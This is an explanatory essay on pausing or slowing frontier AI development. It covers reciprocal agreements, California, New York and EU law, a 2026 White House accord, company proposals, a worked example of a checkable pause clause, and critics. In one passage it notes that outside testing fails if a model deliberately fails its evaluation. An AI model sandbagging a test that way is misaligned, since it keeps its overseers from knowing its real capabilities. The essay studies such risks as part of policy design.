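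A company loses less by holding back under a reciprocal promise, because it does so only while its rivals do. Anthropic has suggested an international mechanism of this kind for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said that all the leading laboratories would need to take part. One holdout can therefore prevent an agreement, and a secret breach can undermine it. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

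A reciprocal promise is also harder to drop if it starts from strong safeguards and signers can relax them only after an outsider finds that a rival has broken it. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, while its current one starts from weaker ones. The finding should also release signers only from the duty that the rival broke, unlike the 1907 balloon declaration, which could release everyone at once.

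Drafters can also require whoever wants to proceed to pay for the missing safeguard, as Sweden did with its reactor owners, provided the payer can produce that safeguard. They could have a developer pay into a fund and let a public body choose the testers, so that the developer can't choose convenient evidence. A small company would find the cost harder to bear than a large one.

### What current law adds

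California's and New York's laws mostly hold developers to their own written commitments. Under California's SB 53, a company that trains the largest models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, closely follows California's law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks, and they can show that they comply by following a detailed, voluntary code of practice.

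| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Publish a policy? | Yes | Yes | Signatories give it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Outside check? | No | No | Signatories must use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
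| Stop? | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable; the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Free to rewrite? | Yes, with published reasons within 30 days | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, with reasons given to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

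Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, under SB 315. An audit can show whether a developer followed its policy, but it doesn't prevent the developer from writing a weak policy.

Companies can rewrite their commitments, which limits what the American laws can do. In California, a company can make a material change first, as long as it gives its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. The law may therefore not require a company to keep a promise to delay that appears only in its own policy.

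Fines of $1 million are also small for these companies. WPXI reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. The maximum European fine, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, is closer to what a delay might cost.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that its controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories' view that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

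The accord is reciprocal only in that rivals signed the same text. It contains no capability threshold and no duty to stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. An auditor can therefore report that a company's controls are "operating as intended" even if the company designed them to do little. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set common standards, which could make the audits easier to compare.

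### The November proposals

Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his November essay, he wanted the law to go further and require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and Mathur reports that regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

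Amodei also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he preferred this to limits on computing power and wanted a qualified federal agency to set the thresholds, but gave no values for them. Under such a law, a company whose model passes a threshold has to show that safety has kept up before it can proceed, whereas if regulators must first find a risk unacceptable, the company can carry on until they act.

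Amodei's other speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Unless an agency extended it, the wait would end on schedule, whether or not anyone had established that the model was safe. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days, and Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. The essay doesn't specify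 threshold values or who would enforce them.

OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance would score 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it in different ways, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

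Models divide text into pieces of different sizes, which may cause confusion when comparing their scores. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, e⁻²⁶⁰, but one divides it into 130 pieces and the other into 100. The first scores e² (about 7.4) and the second e^2.6 (about 13.5), although they predicted the passage equally well. Scoring both models per character on the same text would remove this difference. The score would still measure general ability, so it could not show whether a particular model was good at hacking or biology.

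thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican that would turn much of California's and New York's approach into federal law. It adds an emergency power to shut models down, but it doesn't require developers to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. An Under Secretary of Commerce would enforce it, and states would permanently lose the power to act in this area, so no one else could step in if that official did nothing. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence when sued for harm.

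Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

### Turning a vague promise into one that outsiders can check

Suppose a developer promises, "We will pause if the model is dangerous and safeguards are inadequate." The developer decides what counts as dangerous and adequate, and it could call almost any slowdown a pause, so nobody outside the company could prove it broke the promise. The revisions below use hacking as the example of a danger, and their numbers are only illustrative.

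| Revision | New wording | Flexibility given up |
|---|---|---|
| Define the danger | A model is dangerous if it breaks into a practice computer network, without human help, in at least 20 per cent of attempts. | The company cannot dismiss a result that it considers misleading. |
| Name the tester and the date | A named outside evaluator makes 100 attempts on networks it keeps secret, before anyone else uses the model and every three months afterwards. | The company cannot choose an easier test or launch before the evaluator has finished. |
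| Settle doubtful cases | The model counts as dangerous unless the evaluator is 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 20 per cent. | The company may have to hold back a harmless model. |
| Define the pause | Within 24 hours, the company stops training the model and stops all use of it except safety work. | The company cannot finish a nearly complete training run or keep serving customers. |
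| Define adequate safeguards | The pause ends when ten experts chosen by the evaluator have each spent 200 hours trying to make the protected model carry out a break-in, and all have failed. | The company cannot argue that a different kind of protection is just as good. |
| Limit amendments | Weaker wording takes effect after 90 days, and never for a model that the evaluator has already tested. | The company cannot quickly correct a mistake or respond to a rival. |
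| Publish the results | The evaluator publishes each result, and the date of any pause, within seven days. | The company cannot keep its progress secret. |

The rule for doubtful cases makes the threshold stricter than it looks. With 100 attempts, a model passes only if it succeeds 13 times or fewer. If it succeeds 15 times, the company must pause, although the best estimate of its success rate is below 20 per cent. More attempts would bring the highest passing success rate closer to 20 per cent, so a developer that believes its model is safe has a reason to run them.

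Outsiders could now use public information to detect most breaches, such as a missing required result or a model still on sale the day after the evaluator announced a pause. A developer covered by SB 53 could put the clause in the framework that law requires, which would let California's attorney general seek a fine for a breach.

The clause still misses other dangers, and a company could secretly train a model and never submit it. Drafters could close the second gap by applying the clause to every training run above a stated size and having an auditor check the company's computing records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular audited disclosures of how each company uses its computing power. In the longer version, Larsen and Dean accept that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that extra measures could keep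 the error to about 6 per cent. A small hidden project might still go undetected, but a very large one should be difficult to conceal.

### When a firm trigger does harm

A firm rule can enforce a bad threshold. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019 worries about fake news and impersonation led OpenAI to withhold the full version of GPT-2, which now looks primitive. Even a threshold that names the right danger may take effect too early to be useful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Requiring outside approval for amendments handles this problem better than banning them, since a neutral body can replace a bad test while refusing a change that merely helps the developer. A fixed date for reviewing the threshold would also help.

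Firm triggers also give a company a reason to hide what it finds, as Anthropic argued when it rewrote its policy. An outside tester and a rule that treats untested models as dangerous both weaken that incentive, but neither helps if the model deliberately fails the test. Embedded evaluators could help, because they can look at how the company trained the model as well as how the model performed.

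If a commitment binds only one developer, less careful rivals may gain. Legislation can address this within a country by binding every frontier company, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting it, but foreign rivals are harder to regulate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They follow by learning from American models, borrowing proven methods and sometimes stealing secrets.

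If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would probably preserve the American lead, while limits on computing power or automated research would use up some of it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China. These forecasts depend on how much Chinese developers could do by themselves. An agreement with China would address the problem more directly, but each side would need a way to detect cheating.

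Some critics think legal thresholds would mainly protect the companies that propose them. The Blaze's column argues that large firms can afford compliance and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but that doesn't answer the founder Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that the leading laboratories would write the rules and then keep others out of their group. UA.News quotes the former White House adviser David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture based on fear-mongering" in 2025. It also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. Public debate helps, but the agency would set the thresholds after the debate ended, so it should publish its reasons and consult people outside the industry.

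In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam also warns that everything would depend on the regulator. He complains that Amodei writes for pages about controlling AI but never discusses controlling the officials who could switch it off. An official could block a safe model for political reasons or approve a dangerous one under pressure. A right of appeal would help a company whose model was wrongly blocked. No company would appeal a lenient decision, so someone else, such as a state or an independent evaluator, would need the right to challenge it. Either kind of appeal would slow decisions down.

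Other critics find thresholds too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Like the embryo rule, their ban would set a limit that nobody can yet reach, and no safeguard would lift it. This would remove the need to judge whether safeguards were adequate, but someone would still have to decide which systems counted as superintelligent, before a developer finished building one.
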